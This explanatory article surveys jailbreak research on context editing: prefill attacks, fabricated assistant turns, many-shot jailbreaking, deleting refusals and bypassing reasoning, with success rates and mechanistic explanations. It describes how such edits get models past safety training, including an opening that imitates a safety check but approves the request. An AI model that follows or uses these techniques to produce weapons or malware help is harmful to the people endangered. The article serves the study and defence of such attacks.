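# Restricting who can edit a language model's context: protection against jailbreaks and the cost to users

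## What is a model's context, and who can write to it?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its context is all the text it reads before producing the next piece of its reply: the deployer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any part of the reply already written. In a chat product such as ChatGPT or Claude, the user writes one side of the conversation and the model produces the other, but the model doesn't enforce this division. Software can place any words on the model's side, and the model will continue from them as it would from its own.

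Programmers can write the start of a model's reply themselves so that it follows the format their software needs. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use the same technique to make the model appear to have agreed already, which makes it more likely to comply. Chat products therefore stop users from editing the model's side of the conversation, and some companies apply similar limits to developers who pay for direct access. People disagree about how much misuse these limits prevent and how much legitimate work they block.

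### How a chat becomes one text

Models work with tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or spaces, each with an ID number in a fixed vocabulary. To produce a reply, the model uses the whole context to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the message.

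OpenAI gives an example in its guide to the text format of gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run). The user asks "What is 2 + 2?" and the model answers "2 + 2 = 4." The answer is eight tokens, with each "2" encoded as the number 17 and the "4" as 19. When the model generates the "4", the earlier tokens of its answer are already in its context. The same tokens in the same order give the same probabilities for the next token, whether the model generated them or a person typed them.

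Developers divide a conversation into turns, each with a role: "system" for the standing instructions of the company or developer, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. A chat template, a formatting rule that comes with the model, joins the turns into one text and adds role markers, special tokens reserved for showing where each turn begins or ends. In OpenAI's format, token 200006 opens every message and token 200007 closes it. Other models use other markers, and using the right ones matters. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts many open-weight models, compares two models built on the same base, each of which would perform far worse with the wrong markers. Even with markers, the guide says, "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". In many formats the template finishes by adding the marker that opens an assistant turn. Without that marker,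 the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

OpenAI's sum, with a follow-up question, looks like this to a user and to an API (application programming interface, the channel through which other software sends requests to the model):

| In the chat window | In the list of messages that the API receives |
|---|---|
| A bubble on the user's side: What is 2 + 2? | role: "user"; content: "What is 2 + 2?" |
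| The reply, under the product's name: 2 + 2 = 4. | role: "assistant"; content: "2 + 2 = 4." |
| A second bubble on the user's side: What about 9 / 2? | role: "user"; content: "What about 9 / 2?" |

The words "What about" make sense only because the first two messages are sent along with the third. The second message is ordinary text, so a developer could change it to "2 + 2 = 5." and the template would wrap it in the same markers. In a document on model behavior, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the application always sets the role and the model generates the content. The label "assistant" is therefore the application's claim about a message, and nothing in the basic design verifies it.

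A model has no other record to check its context against, because its parameters do not change during a conversation and it keeps no log of past replies. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe instructions, questions, dialogue history and the model's own reasoning as a single stream of tokens. In this stream, the user marker signals outside text that may be hostile, and the assistant marker signals the model's own output, which the model should trust and continue. Despite this trust, OpenAI's format ranks assistant text below user text when instructions conflict, so an invented assistant turn has little authority as an order. The invented turn works because the model continues from it as if the model had already said it.

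An inserted turn looks much like a real one to the model, but the model can sometimes tell the difference. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's stable preferences on harmless questions, then asked the model whether it had written that text. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 9 to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and raised no false alarms. With more elaborate questioning, it caught 95% of one kind of insertion. The model was asked directly in these tests, however, and *Prefill awareness*, a summary of related tests by Africa, Souly and colleagues, reports that models rarely mention the tampering unprompted.

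Role markers are also a weaker signal than they appear. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to each token. When they put an entire conversation about gardening, including the model's earlier reasoning, inside user markers, the classifier still gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text. At least in that model, the style of the text outweighed the marker. A user who cannot edit the assistant's turns can therefore still imitate them inside a user message, which restrictions on editing do not prevent.

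### Who keeps the record

The model retains nothing between requests, so another system has to store the conversation. With a client-held history, the user's software (the client) stores the conversation and resends it with each request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this as the default for developers who build on Claude, and adds that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". OpenAI also offers this option, and its *Conversation state* includes a code sample labeled "Manually construct a past conversation".

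Developers who store the conversation history routinely edit it, so a model often reads an abridged version of earlier turns. Long conversations outgrow the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, so Google's *Manage application history* tells developers to select which messages to send. OpenAI's guide to gpt-oss tells them to drop the model's earlier reasoning once it has given its final answer, except where the model is using tools.

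With a server-held history, the provider stores the conversation and the client sends only the new message and an identifier for the conversation. OpenAI has a Conversations API for this and also lets developers link a request to the previous response, which it keeps for 30 days by default. Anthropic has a version in beta in which a conversation expires five minutes after its last request. Storing the history on the server changes who can rewrite it, but the model still has to read it all again for each request, so OpenAI bills every earlier token in a chain of responses as input.

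Whether the client or the provider stores the conversation history matters for security. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, tested an attack that consists of little more than an invented assistant turn, and attributed it to providers trusting whatever history the client sends. Providers adopted client-held history because it scales well, whereas storing every user's conversations would be expensive. Microsoft's blog post on the same work, *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), says that ChatGPT and Microsoft's own Copilot are not susceptible because they keep the conversation on their servers. Storing the history there protects only against attacks that rewrite it, so users can still attempt jailbreaks in the messages they type.

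The word "client" can mislead because the client is often another company. A shop that runs a support bot on a provider's API may store the full conversation history on its own computers and could rewrite any of it, while its customers can only send messages. A person who runs an open-weight model at home controls every token in its context. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly lists this freedom to edit both sides of a conversation among the advantages of such models for developers.

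### Refusals, jailbreaks and how researchers count them

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack in which a system's main user tries to get around restrictions on the system's output. For a chat model, a jailbreak is an input that makes the model give help it was trained to refuse.

Researchers measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it gets a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. Ye and colleagues tested models on a published set of 313 harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the requests when they were sent plain or with standard jailbreaks. When the researchers added forged reasoning to the user's message, the rate rose to between 17% and 52% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

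An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how successes were counted. Russinovich and Salem checked every output by hand, while *Many Shot Jailbreaking* (2024) used a second model to detect refusals, and a reply that isn't a refusal can still be useless to a criminal. The number of attempts matters at least as much. Russinovich and Salem tried each of their 11 tasks five times and counted a success if any try worked. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so an attack that works 30% of the time scores 83% over five tries. *Sockpuppetting*, a paper on attacks that write the start of the model's reply, counted a request as broken if any of three openings worked. Its success rates were 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B, up to 38% better than with the usual single opening.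 Counting any success among several tries is a fair way to estimate danger, since an attacker can try more than once, but it is a poor basis for comparing results across papers.

### The edits at issue

The simplest edit is the prefill, text that someone other than the model places at the start of the assistant's reply and that the model then continues. Suppose a program needs a customer's name and address as JSON, a standard data format that encloses its contents in braces. The model may begin with a friendly sentence introducing the data, and the program then fails because it needs its input to start with the data. If the developer prefills a single opening brace, {, the most likely next token is the start of the first data field. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide for earlier Claude models, recommended this technique. The API returns only the continuation,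 so the program has to add the brace back.

A prefill differs in format from a fabricated earlier turn by one token, which marks the end of a message. The template leaves this token off the prefilled message, so the model continues it mid-sentence. A fabricated turn is a complete assistant message that the model never produced, with the end token in place and a new user message after it.

Providers differ in which edits they permit. NIST observes that usage restrictions in general, such as caps on queries, can make attacks harder and may also limit good uses. It is hard to restrict attackers' edits to the context without also restricting ordinary users' edits, because both perform the same operation.

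| Edit | An ordinary use | Why it could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Start the reply (prefill) | Get bare JSON, or keep the good half of an answer and regenerate the rest | The reply can open as if the model had agreed, and the first words influence what follows |
| Invent an earlier assistant turn | Show the model a sample answer in the desired style | The record can contain an offer of help that the model never made |
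| Rewrite or delete an assistant turn | Correct an error before later answers build on it | A refusal can become consent, or vanish |
| Edit one's own message and regenerate | Fix a typo or add a missing detail | The attacker gets another try, with no refusal left in the context |
| Switch models mid-conversation | Pass a hard step to a stronger model | A stricter model inherits text from a more compliant one |
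| Change the reasoning | Repair one faulty step and let the model continue from there | The model tends to act on conclusions that look like its own |
| Change the system prompt | Set a task, a tone or a character | System instructions outrank the user's, so a false permission carries more weight there |

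## Why can the first few words of a reply undo a refusal?

A chat model refuses by producing words of refusal such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", nearly always at the start of its reply. It has no separate step in which it decides whether to help. In a prefilling attack, the attacker starts the reply with words of agreement instead. Among models that accept such openings, researchers have measured success rates from 0.5% to almost 100%.

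### The choice that a prefill skips

Let x stand for everything in the context when the model's turn begins, including the harmful request, and let P(y | x) be the probability that token y comes next. Normally the software samples the first token of the reply from P(y | x). In a prefill attack, as *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) explains, the attacker supplies the first k tokens of the reply, called the prefill p. The software then samples token k + 1 from P(y | x, p). It never samples token 1, so a refusal can't begin there even if the model would have given it 99% of the probability.

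A harmful answer needs an opening that agrees to help and a continuation that delivers the help. Its probability is the product of two numbers:

P(harmful answer | x) = P(agreeing opening | x) × P(harmful continuation | x, agreeing opening)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety-trained model starts its reply to a harmful request by agreeing only once in 1,000 tries, and that it goes on to give harmful content 90% of the time after such an opening. A user who can only send messages then succeeds in 0.09% of tries, while a user who can write the opening of the reply succeeds in 90%. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which the model never agrees on its own but always gives harmful content after an agreeing opening. Such a model would pass any safety test that let it write its own opening.

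The second number can stay high because developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, where people who say they are about to explain something usually do. Safety training comes later and has to counteract that learned pattern.

Writing an agreeing opening into the model's turn is far more effective than asking the model to produce one. In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on six models through APIs. When they put a fixed phrase of agreement into DeepSeek V3's turn, the model gave harmful answers to 57% of 520 requests. When they instead used the user's message to ask for a reply beginning with a set phrase, the rate was 0.6%, since the model still generated its own first words. Putting irrelevant text in the assistant's turn gave a rate of 4%. The attack therefore depends on the text both being in the assistant's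 turn and expressing agreement.

### Why safety training stays near the surface

Qi and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a reply safety training actually changes. They took models from two open-weight families, Llama 2 and Gemma, and compared the base version of each, which has only learned to predict text, with the chat version, which has also had safety training. Both versions read the same harmful answers token by token. At every position the researchers computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

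D = Σ P_chat(y) × log [P_chat(y) / P_base(y)]

The sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary, and D is zero where the two versions make identical predictions. D was high for the first few tokens of the harmful answers and much lower after that, so the chat version predicted the rest of each answer much as a model without safety training would. Researchers use the term "shallow alignment" for safety training whose effect is concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply.

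Qi and colleagues also tested the effect of the opening alone. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", so they started the base models' replies in the same way. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of requests when it wrote its own opening, and to 2% when its reply began "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85% to 1%. A base model already knows from ordinary English how to continue an apology with a refusal, so safety training can produce good scores by teaching the model little more than to open with the apology.

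The usual training methods do little to correct this. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies that people have written, and people do not write replies that start giving dangerous instructions and then break off to refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalizes replies that the model itself produces. Once the model opens almost every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful continuation for the training to penalize.

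Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the opening tokens of a harmful answer to each of 330 requests and had GPT-4 judge what followed. Without prefilled tokens, the model almost never gave a harmful answer. It did so for 42% of the requests with 5 prefilled tokens, 52% with 10, 56% with 20 and 57% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as one would expect if safety training had changed little beyond them.

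Attackers can also get past a refusal at the start of a reply without writing in the assistant's turn. On the same model and requests, trying different token-sampling settings had a 55% success rate, because enough random variation eventually produces an opening that isn't a refusal. Adding a string to the user's message that a computer had optimized to make an agreeing opening likely had a 37% success rate. Blocking prefills therefore prevents the simplest attack but doesn't fix the weakness in the model.

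Llama 2 dates from 2023, and training methods have changed since, but *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) still found a large gap in how strongly two methods suppressed the tokens of harmful answers. Averaged over three models, a standard training method scored 3.3 at tokens 20 to 100, while one whose effect reaches further into the reply scored 9.0. The second method also resisted prefills better.

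### What happens inside the network

A model may continue a harmful answer because it fails to detect the harm, or it may detect the harm and continue anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports the second explanation. As a harmful answer gets longer, the model's internal activity differs more from its activity during a harmless one. This difference is faint at the ordinary words of the answer and becomes clear only when researchers insert the tokens that normally open an assistant turn.

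In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (July 2026), Kwon, an independent researcher, looked for the point at which a model's recognition that a request is harmful fails to produce a refusal. The work mainly used four chat models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Kwon first trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity at the last token of a request to estimate whether the request is harmful. The attack was a short phrase of agreement at the start of the reply.

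Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 100 harmful requests without the attack and only 3 with it. The probe's average score, out of 1, was 0.975 for the harmful requests that the model now answered and 0.055 for harmless requests. As Kwon points out, the attack could not have changed the harmful requests' scores, because the model processes the request before it reaches the prefill and later tokens cannot alter earlier activity. The result still rules out the explanation that the attack works only on requests the model represents as mild.

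How harmful a request was still had some influence on whether the model refused it, but the stronger prefill outweighed that influence. With a weaker, noncommittal prefill, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29, and it was somewhat more likely to refuse those with higher harm scores.

To find out where in the reply this happens, Kwon took the internal pattern that distinguishes harmful requests and added it back while the model was writing. Adding it over the first half of a short stretch of reply, which covered the prefill and about seven further tokens, restored refusals in 42% of cases. Adding it over the whole stretch did no better, at 41%. Adding it over only the second half, when the model was already answering, restored refusals in 6% of cases, even at double strength.

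A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. In another experiment, Kwon blocked attention from roughly the first nine generated tokens to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Removing the same amount of attention from other parts of the context had almost no effect, and neither did blocking attention to the prefill later in the reply.

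A prefill works mostly through the ordinary process of continuing a text, rather than by switching off a safety mechanism that recovers when the connection is cut. Kwon tested this on the base version of the same model, which has no safety training to switch off. Cutting the connections there reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the comparison cut left it at 64%. Safety training adds a weak push toward refusal. With the connections cut, the chat version shifted about eight times as much of the freed probability toward words of refusal as the base version did.

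Even after the rise to 24%, about three-quarters of the replies still did not refuse, so the prefill must influence the reply through other routes. Kwon found one in another part of the network, and it too was present in the base model.

The attack clearly works on larger models, but there is less evidence that this explanation applies to them. In Kwon's checks, the attack reduced refusals from 98% to 24% on a model with 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% on one with 14 billion, and Struppek and colleagues jailbroke models many times that size. However, Kwon ran the full set of internal experiments on only two models. Cutting attention had a similar effect on the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model, but did not clearly restore refusals in its chat version.

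All these models learn by continuing text, so the first words of a reply probably influence what larger models write next too. How strongly a model tends to refuse despite those words depends on its safety training. Kwon tested none of the largest commercial systems, and results from small models can't establish how strong that tendency is in them.

### The chance of turning back

A prefill skips the model's first chance to refuse, but the model can still break off and refuse at any later token. Small differences in how likely it is to do so at each token add up quickly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance is 1% at each of the next 20 tokens. The chance that the model never refuses is then 0.99^20, or about 82%, so it refuses in about 18% of cases. If the chance is 10% per token, it refuses in about 88% of cases, and in more than half of all cases within the first seven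 tokens.

A real model's chance of turning back changes as it writes. Measurements by Qi and colleagues and by Kwon suggest that the chance is highest near the start and shrinks as harmful text accumulates. If it stayed constant, even the 1% model would recover in most long answers, since a 1% chance at each token gives an 87% chance over 200 tokens. A late recovery is also less useful, because the reader already has whatever the model wrote before it stopped.

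*Sockpuppetting* reports this behavior in three small open-weight models. Gemma-7B often continued the opening it was given for a few words and then said it could not help, sometimes in the middle of a thought. Qwen3-8B did this least. The attack succeeded more often on the models that did this less, from 22% of the time on Gemma to 99% on Qwen.

When the same researchers sent the requests without any attack, each of the three models refused more than 93%, and Qwen refused the most. An ordinary safety test would therefore have ranked Qwen as the safest, even though it was the most vulnerable of the three to attack.

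### How often the attack works

Struppek and colleagues ran the broadest test of open-weight models. They devised 23 kinds of opening, wrote five versions of each for every request, and tried them on 50 models. Their 179 requests dealt mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an answer counted as a success only if two separate classifiers rated it as strongly harmful. When an attacker could try all 115 openings, the attack succeeded on nearly every request for most of the large recent models. For the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, it succeeded on 75% of requests. Within most model families, large models were about as vulnerable as small ones.

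People who run an open-weight model themselves don't need a prefill to get past its refusals, because they can alter its parameters to remove them. Struppek and colleagues also tested versions of three models altered in this way, which gave harmful answers to between 78% and 98% of the requests.

On commercial APIs, the provider decides whether to accept a prefill. Li and colleagues tested six models that still accepted them. They used a fixed phrase of agreement, then an opening that a second language model rewrote after each failure. The fixed phrase succeeded on 91% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rewriting the opening raised the success rate from 57% to 99.6% on DeepSeek V3, but only from 4% to 12% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

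The lowest success rates come from a security vendor, Trend Micro. In 2026, Do, a software developer there, used the company's own scanning product to test models for the weakness. He says he tested 11 but gives results for ten. The product made 420 attempts on each model to obtain malicious code or the model's hidden instructions. Seven models accepted the prefill, with success rates from 0.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4 had the second-highest rate, 8.3%. The other three were behind APIs that rejected the prefill, so no attack reached them. One of these was Llama-3.1-8B, on which *Sockpuppetting* reports a 90% success rate when nothing blocks the prefill.

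| Test | Models | Harmful requests | How the test counts tries | Judge | Success with a prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 330 | One try per request, averaged over three runs | GPT-4 | 42–57%, by length of prefill |
| Li and colleagues, fixed opening | Six models reached through APIs | 520 | One opening per request | A language model | 4–91% |
| Li and colleagues, rewritten opening | The same six | 520 | Repeated tries until success or a limit | A language model | 12–99.6% |
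| *Sockpuppetting* | Three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 100 | Any of 3 | Gemma-3-27B | 22–99% |
| Struppek and colleagues, best single kind of opening | Six large open-weight models | 179 | Any of 5 | Two classifiers that must agree | 32% to over 90% |
| Struppek and colleagues, all kinds | The same six | 179 | Any of 115 | Two classifiers that must agree | 75% to nearly 100% |
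| Do | Seven models that accepted the prefill | 30 per goal, in 14 variants | Every try counted separately | Not stated | 0.5–15.7% |

### Why the rates differ so widely

Much of the spread comes from how the studies count successes. Do's 15.7% is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, whereas Struppek and colleagues count a request as broken if any of 115 attempts works. If each attempt on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded independently 15.7% of the time, an attacker who tried all 14 variants on a request would succeed about 91% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some requests fail with every variant and others succeed with several. For Qwen3-32B, which both studies tested, Do's figure is 3.3% and Struppek and colleagues' is 98%, though the studies also used different requests and openings.

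A high rate of harmful answers is also weak evidence that a prefill works unless we know how the model behaves without it. For comparison, Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so the prefill could add at most 17 percentage points. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, prefilling raised the rate from 24% to 90%. Do gives no such comparison.

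The success rate on a single model depends heavily on how the opening is worded. Across six large models, a general promise to help succeeded on 20% of requests, a promise that named the subject of the request succeeded on 47%, and the best kind of opening, which imitated a message from the system, succeeded on 74%. In *Sockpuppetting*, a small change in punctuation and layout raised the success rate on Qwen3-8B from 61% to 98%. The paper suggests that models reject openings too unlike their own style, and none of the three models it tested naturally begins a reply with the agreeing phrase that most studies use.

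Kwon's experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B help explain why a specific opening works better. When the reply to a harmful request began by agreeing to write a poem, none of the continuations contained harmful instructions, compared with 47% under the usual prefill. The opening has to lead toward the harmful content, not just express agreement. Longer commitments were also harder to undo. Adding the internal signal of harm restored refusals in 86% of cases after a one-word agreement, but in at most 12% after a long promise of detailed steps. Tests that use a single short opening are therefore likely to underestimate the danger.

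The measured success rate also depends on which classifier judges the answers. For Qwen3-14B, the most effective kind of opening scored 91% with one of Struppek and colleagues' classifiers and 98% with the other. It scored 55% when they counted only answers that both classifiers rated strongly harmful. The answers counted as successes also vary in content. One of Do's examples is a line of code that makes a web browser show a pop-up message, a standard demonstration of a security flaw that would be of little use to a criminal. Do's success rates therefore can't be used as estimates for weapons requests, or vice versa.

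Some tests may not have delivered a true prefill. Microsoft's Azure service, through which Do tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, accepted a request ending in an assistant message, but Li and colleagues say that OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo do not support prefilling. Azure may have passed the inserted text to the model as a finished message, in which case the model would have started a new reply and could still have refused. That could account for part of the low rates of 1.4% and 0.5%. Many of Do's most successful variants also added fabricated earlier turns, so his figures do not isolate the effect of the prefill.

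Models still differed under identical conditions in Li and colleagues' test, where the two Claude models had the lowest rates. Claude's replies often stopped after a few words, which suggested to the researchers that a separate filter was cutting off harmful output. If so, the low rates reflect the protection of the whole service, and the model alone might do worse.

The benefit of blocking prefills depends on what else an attacker can do. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an attack that rewrites the request and hides it inside an invented scenario succeeded on 64% of requests without changing the assistant's turn. Adding a rewritten prefill raised that to 86%, so blocking prefills would have brought the success rate back down to 64%.

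### Models that reason before answering

Many recent models write out their reasoning before the final answer, with special tokens marking where it begins and ends. This could protect them by giving them hundreds of tokens in which to recognize the harm and switch to refusing before the answer starts. An attacker who controls the format can try to prevent this by writing the start of the reasoning, or by closing the reasoning early and writing the start of the answer.

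Struppek and colleagues placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and the Qwen3 models. In successful attacks, the models usually produced the harmful material in their reasoning, often as orderly steps or working code, and then frequently refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the reasoning already contained the information. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning, but a product that shows only the final answer would have hidden much of this material from the user.

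OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b resisted this version of the attack. Even after trying all 115 openings, the researchers got harmful answers to only 25% of requests. In most cases, the model explained in its reasoning why the request was not allowed and then refused. Its resistance depended on this reasoning, which an attacker could skip. When the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section and placed the prefill in the final answer, the rate rose to at least 99%.

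Skipping the reasoning made the model less capable. On 500 mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally solved 96%, but most of the openings combined with empty reasoning lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points. Struppek and colleagues then wrote an opening that imitated the safety check at the start of the model's usual reasoning, but concluded that the request was allowed. This opening succeeded on 92% of the harmful requests, produced longer answers and lowered the mathematics score by only 5 points.

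This method worked less well on Qwen3-Next Thinking, which usually reasoned even after the token meant to end its reasoning. The best general-purpose opening worked on 32% of requests, and one written to resemble the model's own reasoning worked on 55%. Cutting the reasoning short after that tailored opening raised the success rate to 84%.

Most requests in these tests were for general information, which a model can recall without much reasoning, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. An attack that disables reasoning may be good enough for getting a list of facts but much less useful for planning a difficult technical procedure.

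## What can an attacker gain by changing earlier turns?

An attacker who cannot write the start of a reply may still be able to change earlier turns. The model then writes the whole reply itself and could refuse at the first token, so the edit has to make the model more likely to begin by agreeing. Some of these edits require control over the assistant's turns, which chat products don't give users, but others need only the ordinary buttons of a chat window.

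### A false offer of help

Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft call their method the Context Compliance Attack. The attacker invents one earlier exchange on a sensitive subject. In the invented assistant turn, the model appears to discuss the subject briefly and then offer specific material that it would normally refuse to give. The attacker's final message accepts the offer.

The harmful request is now in the assistant's turn, and the message the model has to answer is a harmless "yes". Microsoft argues in its blog post on the attack that safety training in many systems focuses on the user's latest input. Ordinary text prediction also favors compliance, since a speaker who offers something and hears "yes" usually goes on to provide it.

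Russinovich and Salem tried 11 tasks on 18 models from 2025 or earlier. Both Llama 3.1 models carried out all 11 tasks, GPT-4.5 nine, o3-mini eight and o1 six. Most successes came on the first of five permitted tries. But the tasks varied widely in danger, and OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers, wrote the hate manifesto and the phone scam but not the instructions for methamphetamine, ricin, ransomware or a pipe bomb.

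The two Llama 2 models carried out none of the tasks, although Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to about half of requests when Qi and colleagues prefilled its reply. This is probably because the model still generates the first token of its reply after a fabricated turn, and Llama 2 had a very strong tendency to open with an apology.

Russinovich and Salem do not report how the models behaved without the attack, and some would probably have written the profanity-filled rant about inflation anyway. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, cites an experiment on GPT-5 mini that included this comparison. Adding a scripted exchange in which the model appeared to have already granted a smaller request raised the share of objectionable requests it did not refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%.

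A provider can block fabricated turns by keeping its own record of the conversation or by signing the history cryptographically so that it can detect changes. Neither measure helps with an open-weight model.

### Hundreds of false answers

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills the context with many invented exchanges in which the assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request. The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up patterns from examples in its context. Developers use the same ability when they show a model sample answers in a desired style.

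In *Many Shot Jailbreaking*, five invented exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, a model from 2023, while 256 worked consistently. The researchers extended the attack to about 70,000 tokens without seeing its success level off. They found that the effect of adding examples followed a power law:

average of −log P(harmful answer) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of invented exchanges. C reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is when there are few exchanges, and α is how quickly extra exchanges change that. As n grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the average approaches the constant K. In a hypothetical case with C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the typical probability of a harmful answer is about 0.7% with four exchanges and 54% with 256, so a test with a handful of exchanges would miss the danger almost entirely.

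Standard safety training made the harmful answer less likely at the start but did not reduce α. In the invented case, if training doubled C, the attacker would need four times as many exchanges to get the same result. This is an obstacle only if the context window is too short to hold them. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had higher α, so they learned the harmful pattern faster.

An attacker doesn't need sample answers on the subject of the real request. For a request involving deception, examples from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception, though examples drawn only from discrimination failed. The attacker can therefore use easily obtained examples to request material that is harder to get.

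*Many Shot Jailbreaking* found that harmless in-context learning followed power laws similar to the attack's, which makes the attack hard to train away without weakening that useful ability. *PANDAS*, a follow-up study, looked for more effective ways to choose and word the invented exchanges.

The basic attack required an API in 2024, because ChatGPT and Claude's chat product gave users no way to insert a false history. A small informal experiment on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2025 suggests that this barrier mattered. A programmer sent the model questions from a public multiple-choice test of hazardous biology knowledge, preceded by 100 false exchanges. The model declined to answer 1.5% of the time when the exchanges used the API's real user and assistant roles, but every time when they were a transcript with plain-text labels such as "USER:".

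The model apparently treated the exchanges as its own record when they used the real roles, but treated the labeled transcript as something a user had pasted in. If that holds generally, a provider can remove most of the attack's effect by allowing only the model's real output in the assistant role. One informal test on a single, now superseded model can't establish that it does. The programmer's summary omits the number of questions and the refusal rate without the false exchanges, and it compares the real roles with only one style of label. An attacker also gains much less from a multiple-choice answer than from a set of instructions.

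Earlier evidence suggests the opposite. *Many Shot Jailbreaking* swapped the user and assistant labels, translated the dialogue into other languages, and replaced the labels with "Question" and "Answer". These changes did not stop the attack on Claude 2.0 and seemed to make it more effective, perhaps because safety training had not covered these formats. Anthropic may have trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recognize pasted transcripts, but the informal test does not show whether it would have recognized a better imitation.

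### Removing a refusal

In-context learning can also work against the attacker. Once the assistant has refused, the context contains an example of refusal, and the most likely continuation is another refusal. An attacker therefore benefits from deleting the assistant's refusals as well as from making up turns in which it agrees.

*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) reports automated attacks on six models in five-turn conversations. The attacks succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations, but in 6.6% of those where the model refused the first message. Since 29% of conversations began with a refusal, the success rate in the rest must have been about 74%. This gap exaggerates the effect of the refusal itself, because first-message refusals are more likely with worse requests and stricter models, and attacks are also less likely to succeed later in those cases.

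Jordan tested the effect of earlier turns directly on nine commercial models in August 2026. The final request was for a critical opinion about a type of institution, and in one condition the model had first refused an extreme request on a different subject. The earlier refusal lowered compliance by at least 11.8 percentage points on five models. It raised compliance by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and 10.7 points on Opus 4.5, possibly because the final request looked modest by comparison.

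Even the drops on the five models may not come from the refusal alone, since compliance fell on all nine models when they first answered one harmless factual question. Requests for opinions also differ from the requests that matter most for safety. Jordan also used requests that the models had sometimes refused in public tests. Most of these requests sought something usable, such as instructions or code. Refusing a larger version never significantly increased compliance with the smaller one, and on Opus 5 it lowered compliance by 13.3 points.

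In *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured what an attacker gains by editing the conversation history. Their attack used a planned series of questions that led toward a harmful goal. If the model kept refusing a question, they deleted both the question and the refusal. If it answered with a safety warning, they removed the warning before sending the history back. They also tested a method that leaves the model's answers unchanged and rewrites the attacker's questions as the conversation develops.

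| Model | Planned questions only | Refusals and warnings removed | Questions rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70% | 68% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24% | 32% | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 48% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78% | 82% | 92% |

Removing refusals and warnings from the record added an average of 6 percentage points, and rewriting the questions added about 18. Each figure is based on 50 requests, so a difference of 4 points means two requests, and the results are noisy. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, removing refusals and warnings lowered the rate by 2 points on its own but raised it by 14 when combined with rewriting. The averages still suggest that attackers of these models gained more from persistence and good wording than from tampering with the assistant's turns.

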